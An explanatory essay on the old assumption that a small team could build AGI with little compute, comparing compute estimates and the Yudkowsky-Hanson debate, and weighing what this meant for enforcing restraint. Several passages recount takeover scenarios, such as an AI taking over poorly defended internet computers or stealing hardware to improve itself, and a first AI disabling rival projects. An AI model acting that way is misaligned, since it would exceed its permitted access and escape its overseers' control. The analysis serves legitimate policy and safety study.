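# The assumption that a small team could build AGI with little compute, and what it meant for restraint

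## What exactly was assumed, and what does one need to know to judge it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work. For many years, one influential guess among people who worried about its dangers was that a few clever people would build it by hitting on the right algorithm and running it on computers they already had. Within months or even days, they would have a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. This scenario is nicknamed "brain in a box in a basement". The political lesson drawn from it was that no treaty or law could stop such people, because nobody could find or count them.

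That moral supported coordination pessimism, the view that states and companies will not manage to agree on restraint and keep to it. Restraint here means any agreed or enforced halt, cap or slowdown in the development of AGI. The pessimists had other reasons, such as rivalry between states and the money at stake, that do not depend on how much computing power AGI needs. But the basement argument assumed that AGI would need little, and today's leading systems need a great deal. Developing one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, and the main stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

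### Four claims in one

It helps to take the assumption apart, because it contains four claims that can be true or false separately.

1. AGI needs little compute to train. (Compute is the calculation that goes into training or running an AI system, or the chips that supply it.)
2. A few people can find the missing idea.
3. Their work would leave no visible trace.
4. Therefore nobody can enforce restraint.

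Steven Byrnes still holds a version of the view, and in *Foom & Doom 1* he puts numbers on much of it. He guesses that an AGI with human ability and speed will need something like one consumer gaming card, both to train from scratch and to run. He estimates that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence will take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. Once people know the method, he expects tens of thousands of actors around the world to be able to use it. Byrnes expects AGI to come from a different learning algorithm, closer to that of the human cortex, which nobody has yet found, so his estimates don't apply to large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. He acknowledges that most AI safety researchers place the scenario somewhere between very unlikely and already refuted.

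How much compute AGI needs depends partly on what counts as AGI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as a system that equals or surpasses humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures them with test batteries that psychologists use on people. For Byrnes, AGI must be able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue with no human help. A system might pass the psychologists' tests and still be unable to build such a company, so an estimate of the compute needed for one target doesn't carry over to the other.

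The claim about team size is harder to judge than it looks. Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years starts only once the new method already does something impressive. It leaves out the search for the method, and he says himself that people have spent decades and billions of dollars looking for the cortex's algorithm without success. So AGI could take little compute to train but a whole research field to find, with a small group supplying the last step. Or three people could have the decisive idea, find that it needs a hundred thousand chips, and look for a rich partner.

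Large training runs are hard to hide because, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains, they often take thousands of specialised chips in one data centre that draws a great deal of power. A project that needed little compute would lack these signs but might still leave others, such as papers, hirings and talkative colleagues. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that rather few researchers can currently advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit the best of them into a secret programme unnoticed. Such traces are less help with the researchers who worry Byrnes, because they publish their toy models openly and a regulator would see the work without being able to tell that it mattered.

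If a few people could build AGI with little compute and without being detected, the law could do very little to stop them. But restraint could still fail even if AGI required an enormous, conspicuous data centre. Governments might lose track of chips, refuse to let rivals inspect their military sites, or prefer to race. Evidence about the size of training runs can therefore remove one reason for pessimism, but it cannot by itself show that restraint would work.

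### How much is a lot of compute?

Researchers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers with decimals. FLOP measures the total amount of computation, while FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. People write these large numbers in shorthand, so 1e14 means a 1 followed by fourteen zeros.

One also has to know whether the count refers to training or inference. Training produces a model by adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) over a vast quantity of examples. Inference is the use of the finished model. Barnett says that training a leading system today takes perhaps 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs), while running it takes a single cluster of a few GPUs. "AGI on a small computer" could therefore refer to either training or inference. The basement scenario requires training to take little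 compute, whereas in present systems only inference does. The difference has become somewhat less clear-cut since developers began to build reasoning systems, which work through intermediate steps before they answer and so use more compute on each question.

For a sense of scale, take GPT-4, the model that OpenAI released in March 2023. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, estimates its training compute at 2.1e25 FLOP. Now take a good gaming card, the RTX 4090. NVIDIA, its maker, lists a peak of 82.6 trillion FLOP/s for ordinary arithmetic and 165.2 trillion for the 16-bit matrix arithmetic that AI training mostly consists of. A round 1e14 FLOP/s lies between the two. A year has about 3.15e7 seconds, so:

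- one card for one year: 1e14 × 3.15e7 ≈ 3e21 FLOP
- GPT-4 in card-years: 2.1e25 ÷ 3.15e21 ≈ 6,700

A hobbyist with one card would need more than 6,000 years. Epoch marks its figure as low-precision because it worked from the hardware and the length of the run. If the estimate is wrong by a factor of two, the answer becomes about 3,300 or 13,000 card-years, and either would still be impractical for a hobbyist. For the industry, a run of this size has become small. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that a single site could by then do more than 20 such runs every month.

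Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to need a thousandth of the training compute that language models were using in 2022. Taking GPT-4 as the reference, that is about 2e22 FLOP, or six to seven card-years. Someone with a dozen gaming cards could finish the training in about seven months, and the electricity bill would not attract attention.

Full use of a card is a generous assumption. The usual measure of real use is model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU, which *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) defines as

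MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP needed per token) ÷ the chip's peak FLOP/s

where a token is a word or a piece of one. MFU falls below 100% largely because a processor can do arithmetic faster than the memory can feed it numbers. While it waits for data the chip looks busy and calculates little. Training across many chips adds further waiting, because they must keep exchanging results, and when a run breaks down it takes time to get back to speed.

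The share of a chip's peak speed that training achieves varies a good deal. *Asuka-FM* (2026), an image generator small enough for its developers to train on a single RTX 4090, ran at about 84 trillion FLOP/s, or 51% of the card's peak. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run on data-centre chips that reached only 21% in steady operation, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts. If gaming cards reached 21% on a model like GPT-4, the computing time needed would rise from about 6,700 card-years to about 19,000.

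They might not manage even that, because gaming cards are a poor substitute for a data centre. The cards have little memory and communicate slowly with each other, as Schultheis and Alistarh (2025) note in *LLMQ*. With careful engineering, the two researchers kept utilisation at around 50%, but on modest models of 7 billion parameters on one mid-range card and 32 billion on a workstation with four RTX 4090s. The weights of the top open models come to around a terabyte, by Barnett's account, and an RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so it would take more than forty cards to hold such a model, before adding the working space that training requires.

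Published figures for training compute, as Epoch AI uses the term, also cover only the final run and leave out the experiments before it. Including those experiments can reverse a comparison between models. GPT-5's final run took less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more in total. A small team looking for a new idea also uses compute on attempts that fail, so the compute for the run that finally works is a lower bound on what it needs.

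### First builders and followers

None of these numbers stands still. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, trace such falls to two causes. Chips get cheaper for the work they do. And there is algorithmic progress, improvement in methods that lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute; for that ImageNet task, better algorithms halved the compute every nine months between 2012 and 2022. They write the combination as

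p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends, f_h converts the money into operations at the going price of hardware, and f_a converts the operations into the performance p of the finished model. Both functions improve over time, so a given performance takes less money and more actors can reach it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given sum also buys more performance, and this performance effect benefits large spenders as well as small ones. By the time a small laboratory can afford the performance the leader reached some years ago, the leader has usually reached a higher one.

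The first builder is the group that first reaches a capability. A follower is any group that reaches it later and can draw on the first builder's results. The first builder can't use some of the shortcuts available to a follower. A follower can download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, or use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation only works if a stronger model already exists.

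Much confusion comes from using evidence about one position to settle a question about the other. *Puro-2B* (2026) is a language model with about 2 billion parameters. A small laboratory trained it on RTX 5090 gaming cards for under $5,090, as its own counterpart to Qwen2-1.5B, an earlier model from the Chinese company Alibaba. At the rental price of $0.31 an hour, that budget buys a little under two years of time on one card. This is good evidence that a poor laboratory can follow, but hardly any evidence that one could have gone first. Similarly, we can infer from the size of GPT-4's training run who could build such a model in 2022, but very little about who will be able to in 2032.

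The basement scenario is a claim about who builds AGI first, and it should not happen under the assumptions that Pilz and colleagues start from. They assume that compute largely determines what a model can do and, in the simplest version, that everyone has equal access to better methods. The developer that spends the most on compute then gets there first. The basement scenario rejects equal access and supposes that one small group privately has a version of f_a so much better than everyone else's that its tiny budget beats their enormous ones. Pilz and colleagues expect private advantages to favour large developers instead, because they employ many talented researchers and can keep their discoveries to themselves. That seems right as a description of recent years, but it is an argument about likelihood, and someone who believes in an undiscovered algorithm that needs far less compute will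 not find it decisive.

The positions of both the leaders and the followers matter for restraint. If the first builder must be a large spender, governments know roughly where to look, and for a period a rule for a few companies covers the most capable systems. Pilz and colleagues say that such oversight addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time". How long depends on the followers. A permanent limit has to hold against every group that can reach a fixed level of danger, even if the leaders could by then go far beyond it.

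Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, considers restraint workable while dangerous models require large clusters that governments can monitor. If algorithmic progress continued until a single consumer GPU could train such a model, he thinks control through compute would probably become infeasible. Older writers assumed that a small team with little compute could build AGI first, whereas Barnett treats building it with so little compute as a possible later result of algorithmic progress. Did the age of large training runs remove this reason for pessimism about coordination, or did it turn a claim about who builds AGI first into a claim about how long the builders will stay few and easy to find?

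## Who made the claim before 2020, and on what grounds?

The claim's main author is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett works. In the 2000s the institute was a small team that hoped to build AGI itself. Its website in 2006 asked for money to create a self-improving AI, according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of predictions by Yudkowsky and his chief critic. So when Yudkowsky wrote about a few people finding the key to intelligence, he was describing something close to his own plan.

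### Any small team, or some small team?

Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, called it an extremely questionable assumption that large computers are what makes AI possible. He suggested that researchers need some minimum understanding of intelligence to build AI, and that this minimum falls as their hardware improves. His extreme example was natural selection, which produced human minds through an enormous amount of brute computation, without any understanding of intelligence.

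Yudkowsky's sliding scale is weaker than the claim that AGI needs little compute, because it allows that a company with a hundred thousand chips and a poor grasp of why its models work could also build AGI. He worried about that case because more computing power makes it easier to combine poorly understood techniques and doesn't make the result safe. But he thought the necessary machines were already everywhere, and that the world lacked the knowledge to build AGI with them.

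Later that year Yudkowsky debated Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on a blog about "foom", a very fast increase in one AI's abilities as it improves itself. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. The boldest statement about hardware is in a comment under one of them, where Yudkowsky suspected that one could build a mind of roughly human power on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even from 1996. He thought a substantially smaller computer would be enough if a superintelligence designed the mind. He added that this was a rough guess with "no real numbers behind it".

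In his main posts, he imagined an AI that starts on a cluster of a thousand processors rather than a desktop. It improves itself so slowly that it would need fifty years to make the changes it has already planned. Then it takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rents a bigger cloud, and the extra computing power sets off rapid growth. The builders need little compute partly because their AI acquires the rest itself, so the scenario works only in a world already full of computers.

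When the two men debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011, Yudkowsky said that he and his colleagues "tend to visualize" a brain in a box in a basement, a phrase he had borrowed from someone else. In this scenario, a programming team much like the AGI projects of the day finds some new deep insights, combines them with what other scientists have published, and works in its basement until it has an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. Yudkowsky thought it likely that some team would do this, but he did not say that any competent group could.

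*Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, considered possible bottlenecks, including hardware, and judged them unlikely to matter much. Muehlhauser and Salamon's *Intelligence Explosion* (2012) argued more cautiously for a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 and a good chance that vastly superhuman AI would follow. Neither of these two claims depends on how many people build the AI.

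Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to frame the question so that evidence could settle it. He borrowed the multiplication factor k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of neutrons that one neutron goes on to release. For AI, k loosely means the further improvement that one improvement makes possible. If k is below one, progress dies out. If it is slightly above one, AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, a view he attributed to Hanson. If it is well above one, the first system to pass the threshold pulls far ahead without needing new chip factories at first, because it can rewrite its software or buy or steal "orders of magnitude more hardware on clustered servers".

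In that paper, Yudkowsky also wrote that he expected AI to be "mostly about algorithms rather than lots of hardware" (quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*), but he could not rule out a large agency running its project on huge amounts of hardware from the beginning. His opponents sometimes put the small-team claim more starkly than he did. In a passage from *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes a small team with tiny resources that finds one big innovation in software architecture, whereas Yudkowsky usually spoke of several. Muehlhauser (2016) reprints the passage in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*.

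### The brain as proof

One ground for the claim is the brain, which is generally intelligent yet weighs less than a laptop bag and runs on about 20 watts. If we can estimate how much calculation it does, we know an amount that is enough for general intelligence and can check whether our computers have reached it.

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the whole brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, and got about 1e13 operations per second. Ray Kurzweil preferred 1e16 in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The most thorough attempt is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the funder Open Philanthropy. The method he trusted most, counting what neurons and synapses do, gave 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. He thought it more likely than not that 1e15 would be enough, and less than 10% likely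 that the task needed more than 1e21. The gaming card from the previous section, at about 1e14, has ten times Moravec's figure and a tenth of Carlsmith's 1e15.

Moravec and Kurzweil forecast AI from the falling price of hardware, and did not assume that a small team could build it with little compute. Moravec expected supercomputers to be powerful enough about twenty years before personal computers were. Yudkowsky conceded that Moravec's forecast of 2008 hardware was roughly right, but was dismissive of the step from hardware to minds. He thought evolution had designed the brain rather badly. Neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second, so a brain that has to react quickly can take only a few dozen steps in sequence and compensates with enormous parallelism. A processor running at two billion cycles a second wouldn't need those workarounds. He took the brain's computing power as an upper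 limit on what AI would need, and probably a high one.

The argument is valid, because a working example shows that an amount of compute is enough without showing that it is necessary. But how much more efficient than the brain a design could be is conjecture. Even the upper limit, the brain's own compute, is uncertain by a factor of a million, judging by the gap between Carlsmith's likely figure and his cautious one.

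There is a worse gap. All these numbers are rates, and they concern running a mind. Nobody can read off from them what it takes to train one. Suppose, generously, that an AI could learn as efficiently as a child does, and that its education took twenty years of brain-equivalent computing, or about 6.3e8 seconds:

- at 1e13 FLOP/s: 6.3e21 FLOP, or 2 years on one gaming card
- at 1e15 FLOP/s: 6.3e23 FLOP, or 200 card-years
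- at 1e17 FLOP/s: 6.3e25 FLOP, or 20,000 card-years

The lowest figure is within reach of a hobbyist and the middle one within reach of a small company, but the highest is three times the training compute of GPT-4. The brain argument therefore doesn't settle whether a small team would have enough compute to train AGI, even on the assumption most favourable to the argument.

The argument also depends heavily on that assumption. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the learning system a newborn starts with, and the builders of an AI have to supply the equivalent through insight or compute. Yudkowsky's own scale supports this point, since it puts natural selection at the brute-force end. The brain shows that an efficient learner is physically possible, but biology has no bearing on whether researchers will find one before somebody succeeds with an inefficient learner and a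 very large cluster.

### A short recipe

In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky responded to the worry that the efficient design might be impossibly complicated. He pointed out that human DNA comes to about 750 megabytes, at least 90% of which he thought was junk, and that the rest has to specify the whole body. He concluded that the brain's design was simpler than Microsoft's Windows Vista operating system and couldn't contain a thousand separate deep principles. From reading an encyclopedia of cognitive science and comparing what it explained with what it didn't, he guessed that the field needed about ten more insights the size of Judea Pearl's work on causality, though he acknowledged that this was intuition. Later that evening, when Hanson pressed him on how many such advantages the box would need to beat the world, he said one or two.

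The genome does limit how long the recipe can be, but even a short recipe can take a lot of computation to carry out. A few pages of equations describing the weather can keep a supercomputer busy for weeks, and something similar seems to have happened with language models. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* says that the key idea of the Transformer, the network design behind these models, was super simple, and that the main difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4 was a lot more compute and the engineering to use it. If that is right, Yudkowsky had a point about the recipe, but training still took a lot of compute.

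His other biological argument compared humans with chimpanzees, which by his figure share about 95% of our DNA and have nearly the same brain areas. The two lines split only some five million years ago, too recently for evolution to have built much new machinery. Yet humans run the planet and chimpanzees play no part in the economy. He concluded that a small change to a mind's design can enormously change what it can do, and that a programming team might stumble on such a change.

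In 2008 he called this "only a light suggestion". He wrote that the human advantage might be the sum of many adaptations, and that the comparison might not apply to AIs that programmers build. He also saw, but thought minor, the difficulty that evolution changed the brain's size and software together. The human brain is three times as large as that of a standard primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex is six times as large. Someone who believes that intelligence comes from adding compute to a fairly fixed design can therefore cite the same comparison with apes. Either way, evolution was changing a brain that was already an impressive computer, so the last step may look easy because earlier evolution had already done the rest.

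Hanson doubted that the difference between humans and chimpanzees lay in the individual brain at all. He suggested that chimpanzees could do many jobs in our society if they were willing to be told what to do. He thought humans became powerful through language and the culture they have accumulated with it. If some people were given better brain architecture and left in a forest, he argued, the rest of us would still outcompete them because we have the larger base. This is a good reply to the idea that a clever design wins even when it starts from nothing, but it is weaker against an AI that can read everything we have written. Hanson left more room for that possibility than the forest example suggests, since he expected machines to somehow inherit what is in our heads.

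### How far does one idea go?

Hanson's best historical case was Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. He then led a skilled group that put this plan into practice, and in 1968 he showed an audience in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson argued that if any small team was going to pull far ahead of the rest of the world through a few key insights, it was this one. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. He concluded that most tools also need "thousands of small insights" that accumulate among a large community of builders and users.

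Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools never fed back strongly enough into the intelligence making them, whereas an AI that rewrites its own code would. This saves the theory of foom, but it doesn't help much with the earlier stage, when ordinary humans have to get the AI to the point where it can improve itself. At that stage the team is in Engelbart's position, and Hanson's objection applies in full.

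In the debate, Hanson listed what makes one competitor much better than the rest, and one item, lumpy design, captures the disagreement. When quality depends on a few crucial choices, competitors differ widely and a small group can win by choosing well, but when it depends on many small choices, large and well-connected groups do better. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was lumpy. He often compared it with the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942, where a small group of physicists crossed a threshold and the reaction began to grow by itself. The physicists had a decisive idea, the chain reaction, which Leo Szilard had thought of years before, but they also needed fifty-seven layers of uranium and graphite.

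AlexNet is a recent example from AI that both sides can use. Three researchers in Toronto trained this image-recognition program on two gaming cards in 2012, and people usually date the rise of deep learning from it. That closely resembles the small team with little compute that the claim describes. But *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* points out that AlexNet's main ingredients already existed. The team's important step was to write its code to run on graphics processors, which let it train a far larger network than before within a week. A few people did change the field with cheap hardware, but they did it by showing that more computing power gives better results.

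### If only the idea is missing

The remaining ground was that, in the 2000s, computers had been getting faster for decades while AI seemed to be making little progress, so it was natural to think that software was the bottleneck. Critics of Moravec and Kurzweil argued on this basis that fast computers would not produce AI if nobody knew how to program them.

In *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010), Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg argued that if the critics are right and the software takes decades longer than the hardware, computing power will keep getting cheaper in the meantime. When someone finally writes the program, the world will have far more capacity than it needs, and the program's owners could run a great many copies or run it very fast. Muehlhauser and Salamon made the same argument in 2012 under the name "computing overhang", which other writers call "hardware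 overhang". They presented it as a possibility if the algorithms proved very hard to find. The argument is mainly about how abruptly AI would arrive, not who would build it. It supports the claim about small teams if one also assumes that the overhang is so large that even a poor group's share of the world's computers is enough.

Yudkowsky believed that a small team could build AGI with little compute. He described several overhangs, or advantages not yet exploited: the unprotected computers on the internet, the speed of silicon compared with neurons, and experimental data that humans had gathered but not used well. He thought computing hardware had "run so far ahead of AI theory" that getting the theory right would cause a sudden jump in AI capability.

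This can hold when AGI arrives only if the builders have left the hardware idle until then. But between 2012 and 2020, the compute used in training runs doubled about every six months, according to the figure in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, because researchers kept finding that larger runs gave better results. An industry that buys chips as fast as it can get them leaves little overhang for someone else with a new idea to exploit, unless the idea makes far better use of each chip.

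A different overhang has replaced it, however. Training a leading system takes far more chips than running it, so whoever has trained one can use the same chips to run thousands of copies. Much of what Shulman and Sandberg feared therefore still applies, but the spare capacity now belongs to the owners of the big cluster.

### Hanson's case, and the score so far

Hanson accepted that machines would eventually do most of the world's thinking, but he disputed that one machine and its makers would get there alone. In 2011 he compared a mind to New York, saying that both are powerful because of how much they contain. Few people would move to a new city in the desert just because it was better planned, and an AI that started out knowing hardly anything would likewise be far behind, however elegant its design. He expected the knowledge and skills to accumulate across many projects that copied and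 traded with one another, as firms do. He also thought the first human-level machines were somewhat more likely to be computer emulations of scanned brains. Still, he gave Yudkowsky's scenario a small chance and was glad that someone was working on it.

After the 2011 debate, he also wrote that AI succeeds when hardware costs fall enough "to implement old methods more vigorously", a claim that has held up well.

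*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reviews some 700 pages of the debate, about fifteen years after it began, for predictions that events had tested. It finds Hanson slightly ahead. He was right that AI designs would converge, that an improvement in one project would help others, and about compute, which the review considers perhaps the central trend of the period. Yudkowsky was right that AI would come before brain emulations. He was also right to dismiss Cyc, a project Hanson had admired, which tried to type common knowledge into a computer as millions of logical statements.

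The reviewer doesn't pick a winner on whether human knowledge matters. AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without seeing any human games, as Yudkowsky would have hoped, but GPT-4 learned from a large part of everything people have written. I would not have expected either man to predict a general learning method that absorbs human content in bulk, using a great deal of compute, rather than ignoring it, as Yudkowsky's box might, or having it entered by hand, as in Cyc.

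Several commenters thought the verdict on compute too harsh. One imagined sending either a batch of modern chips or only the research papers back to 2008. He argued that people would have made rapid progress with the papers, but would have needed years to work out what to do with the chips. He may be right, but even for a small GPT model, he describes the researchers of 2008 wiring existing graphics cards together into a supercomputer or ordering special chips from a factory, either of which goes far beyond Yudkowsky's desktop.

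The reviewer answered that between 2012 and 2020, better algorithms cut the compute needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 44, while the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than 10,000-fold. Together these gains come to about 5.6 factors of ten, and hardware supplied about four of them. Another commenter objected to treating the 44 as a general gain in efficiency, because it counts only FLOP and doesn't translate directly into an equal saving of time. These figures describe how people made progress in those eight years, so they don't rule out an undiscovered algorithm that needs far less compute.

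Hanson was right that improvements would spread between projects. If ideas leak quickly, a lone team in a basement will struggle to keep a decisive secret and is less likely to build AGI first. But the leaks also make restraint harder, because they help other teams build AGI after the first one does.

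## Why did it seem to make restraint unenforceable?

Whether people can hold back a technology depends on how many of them have to cooperate. In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Yudkowsky sorted plans for dealing with such risks on this basis. A local strategy works if one group brings enough talent, money and determination to it. A majoritarian strategy works if most of a large existing group, such as a country's voters or the members of the United Nations, act a certain way. A unanimous strategy needs everyone to cooperate, because one defector or a small group can wreck it.

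He thought a local effort could speed up a technology, but slowing one down took a majority and halting one tended to take unanimity. He considered strategies that needed unanimity unworkable. He had more respect for those that needed a majority, but warned that they take decades of work and a good deal of luck. A hundred million dollars of funding is hard to get, he wrote, but vastly easier than a global political change.

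### Who counts as everyone?

A halt to AGI development needs the consent only of those who could otherwise build AGI. If building it takes a giant data centre, they may be a handful of companies and the governments with authority over them. If a small team could build it with little compute, they include anyone who has a computer and might hit on the right idea.

Laws don't usually need the consent of everyone they bind, and a law against burglary is useful even if the police miss some burglars. Halting AI seemed different to Yudkowsky because he believed that a single failure of enforcement could be fatal, and that a majority would have no way to find the people it needed to stop.

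Yudkowsky compared AI to nuclear weapons, which governments try to restrain mainly by controlling plutonium and enriched uranium. He could imagine rules that effectively controlled a small set of extremely expensive computers, but the raw materials for AI were already in people's watches, phones and dishwashers. He was still making this argument in *AGI Ruin* in 2022. He wrote that we are separated from danger "only by missing knowledge", and asked readers to imagine that lumps of enriched uranium had powered the world's cars and ships before Szilard thought of the chain reaction.

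He therefore had little faith in regulating supercomputers, the closest thing to a limit on chips that he discussed. He expected the whole AI community to fight such rules, and he pointed out that "yesterday's supercomputer is tomorrow's laptop". This is a separate claim from the one that AGI needs little compute. It would be true even if the first AGI needed the largest machine on Earth, because later developers could wait for such a machine to get cheaper. It is a good argument against a permanent halt that relies on controlling big computers, but a much weaker one against a ten-year halt.

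Yudkowsky did think computing power mattered, and he considered any technology that increased it a net negative. As a joke, he proposed a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. In a more serious example, a well-meaning international consortium develops molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom, and prevents every direct accident and attack. But the technology also makes very powerful computers possible, and these spread around the world, either because people get past the restrictions on them or because nobody tried to impose any. Somebody then uses one to build an unsafe AI by brute force.

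### Building the safe one first

Yudkowsky argued that if a single AI could destroy humanity whatever other AIs did to protect us, and no AI could stop researchers from building more, then a destructive one would eventually be built. He compared this to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs turns up. Some people hoped to build AIs that would choose not to grow beyond a fixed level of ability. He replied that these would make no difference unless they could also defeat AIs without that limit or prevent them from being built.

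The way out was for somebody's AI to end the risk from further AI projects. Yudkowsky thought there might be a first-mover effect, in which the future depends mostly on whichever mind first crosses some threshold, such as the ability to rapidly improve itself. In one of his examples, two projects are almost level, but one AI works out how proteins fold three days before its rival. It therefore gets nanotechnology six hours earlier, which is enough time to disable the other project. If the winner is hostile or indifferent to people, everyone dies, but if it is what Yudkowsky called a Friendly AI, one designed to reliably do people good, it can prevent any hostile AI from doing harm.

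This replaced the impossible political task of persuading the world to stop with an extremely difficult technical one. One group had to build a Friendly AI on the first try, before anyone else built an AI to a lower standard. Yudkowsky summed up his outlook as "the first AI must be Friendly", and the institute he had co-founded hoped to build it.

The plan relied on AGI needing little compute. That would make a halt hopeless, because nobody could stop the other small teams, but it would also give a small team of safety researchers a chance of winning. Yudkowsky wrote that he wouldn't spend much effort fighting limits on supercomputers, since he didn't expect "the good guys" to need them. If AGI requires very large spending on chips, other people's projects are easier to find, but a hundred million dollars is no longer enough for the local strategy.

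Yudkowsky said he would change strategy if AI turned out to develop without sharp jumps. If the first AI couldn't do catastrophic damage alone, and a majority of Friendly AIs could hold off a few bad ones, he thought ordinary legislation might be enough. It could require researchers to publish their safety plans or penalise those whose AIs caused harm. Some people would break these laws, but the world would survive. His case against relying on legislation therefore depended on beliefs about both how suddenly AI becomes dangerous and who can build it. The size of today's training runs is evidence mainly about who can build it.

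The plan also risked intensifying the race, since a group that joins because it thinks nobody can stop the race becomes another competitor. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* is an online discussion of whether that early strategy was wise. One participant separates the plan to build Friendly AI from the effort to warn people about unsafe AI. He sees a strong case, at least at first glance, that the warnings brought AGI closer, though he also credits them with helping to create the field of AI safety research. The discussion also mentions the alternative of producing more geniuses by cloning or embryo selection and leaving the problem to them. Yudkowsky had answered a broader form of this idea in 2008. He doubted that enhancing humans would necessarily be easier or safer than building Friendly AI, and he doubted that anyone could make enhancement arrive first if AI was naturally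 the easier technology.

### Knowledge without materials

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had already made the underlying point to a much larger audience. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), published in *Wired* magazine, warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were threatening to make humans an endangered species. Joy wrote that accidents and abuses of these technologies were within reach of individuals and small groups, who would need no large facilities or rare raw materials (extracts reproduced on a University of Washington course page), and he called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

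Joy drew the opposite political conclusion to Yudkowsky's. He wanted people to give up the most dangerous lines of research, which he called relinquishment. If a dangerous project needs only knowledge, a society that wants to prevent it has to control knowledge, because there is no material like uranium to restrict. Joy's main suggestion for doing so was an oath for scientists and engineers, modelled on the one doctors take.

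In *Accelerating AI*, the Northwestern University law professor John McGinnis (2010) argued that relinquishment would have to take the form of specific legal prohibitions, and that these were certain to fail under the technology and politics of the time. He didn't expect any country to give up AI research alone, and he thought a global agreement would face the obstacles that had defeated nuclear disarmament. He cited Iran and North Korea to show how hard it is to persuade hostile states to give up nuclear weapons, and added that international institutions can't verify a ban on making them.

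He thought a treaty on AI would be much harder to verify than one on nuclear weapons. A nuclear bomb requires a few known technologies and a lot of infrastructure, but there are many routes to AI, some still undiscovered. "Artificial intelligence research can be done in a garage," he wrote, and institutions no richer than colleges were already doing it. He concluded that verifying a treaty was "a nonstarter", and that a government would struggle to enforce a ban even on its own residents. Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong also treated verification as a central difficulty for any AI treaty.

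McGinnis was right that people could do AI research in a garage, and they still can. But a treaty could leave garages alone if the last step, training the dangerous system, needed a much larger facility. He moved from research to the finished system without discussing the difference, which is reasonable only if the system can also be built in a garage. He did add the qualifier "at least at current levels of technology". His nuclear comparison is also less discouraging than he made it sound. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, more than eighty years after the first bomb, and inspectors could argue over Iran's programme because it needed buildings full of centrifuges.

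In 2016, four years after AlexNet, the lawyer Matthew Scherer gave a more careful account of the practical problem in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*. He called AI research discreet, because it needs little visible infrastructure, and diffuse, because people working on one project can live in different countries. An inspector would therefore have no obvious place to visit. Developers can also combine components that others made earlier for different purposes, and an outsider may not be able to tell from the finished system how it works.

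Scherer still saw a role for law. He proposed an agency that would certify AI systems as safe, with limited liability for the makers of certified systems and much stricter liability for the makers of uncertified ones. This would give companies a reason to come forward, so the agency wouldn't have to find them. That could work well for products that injure people one at a time, but it would have done little to address Yudkowsky's worry. Nobody would be left to sue if the first AI killed everyone, and a team that expects to take over the world may not care about its liability.

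### Easy nukes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general form of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagined a history in which Szilard discovers that anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A real bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only a large industrial effort can produce. We were lucky, since nobody knew beforehand that physics would turn out this way.

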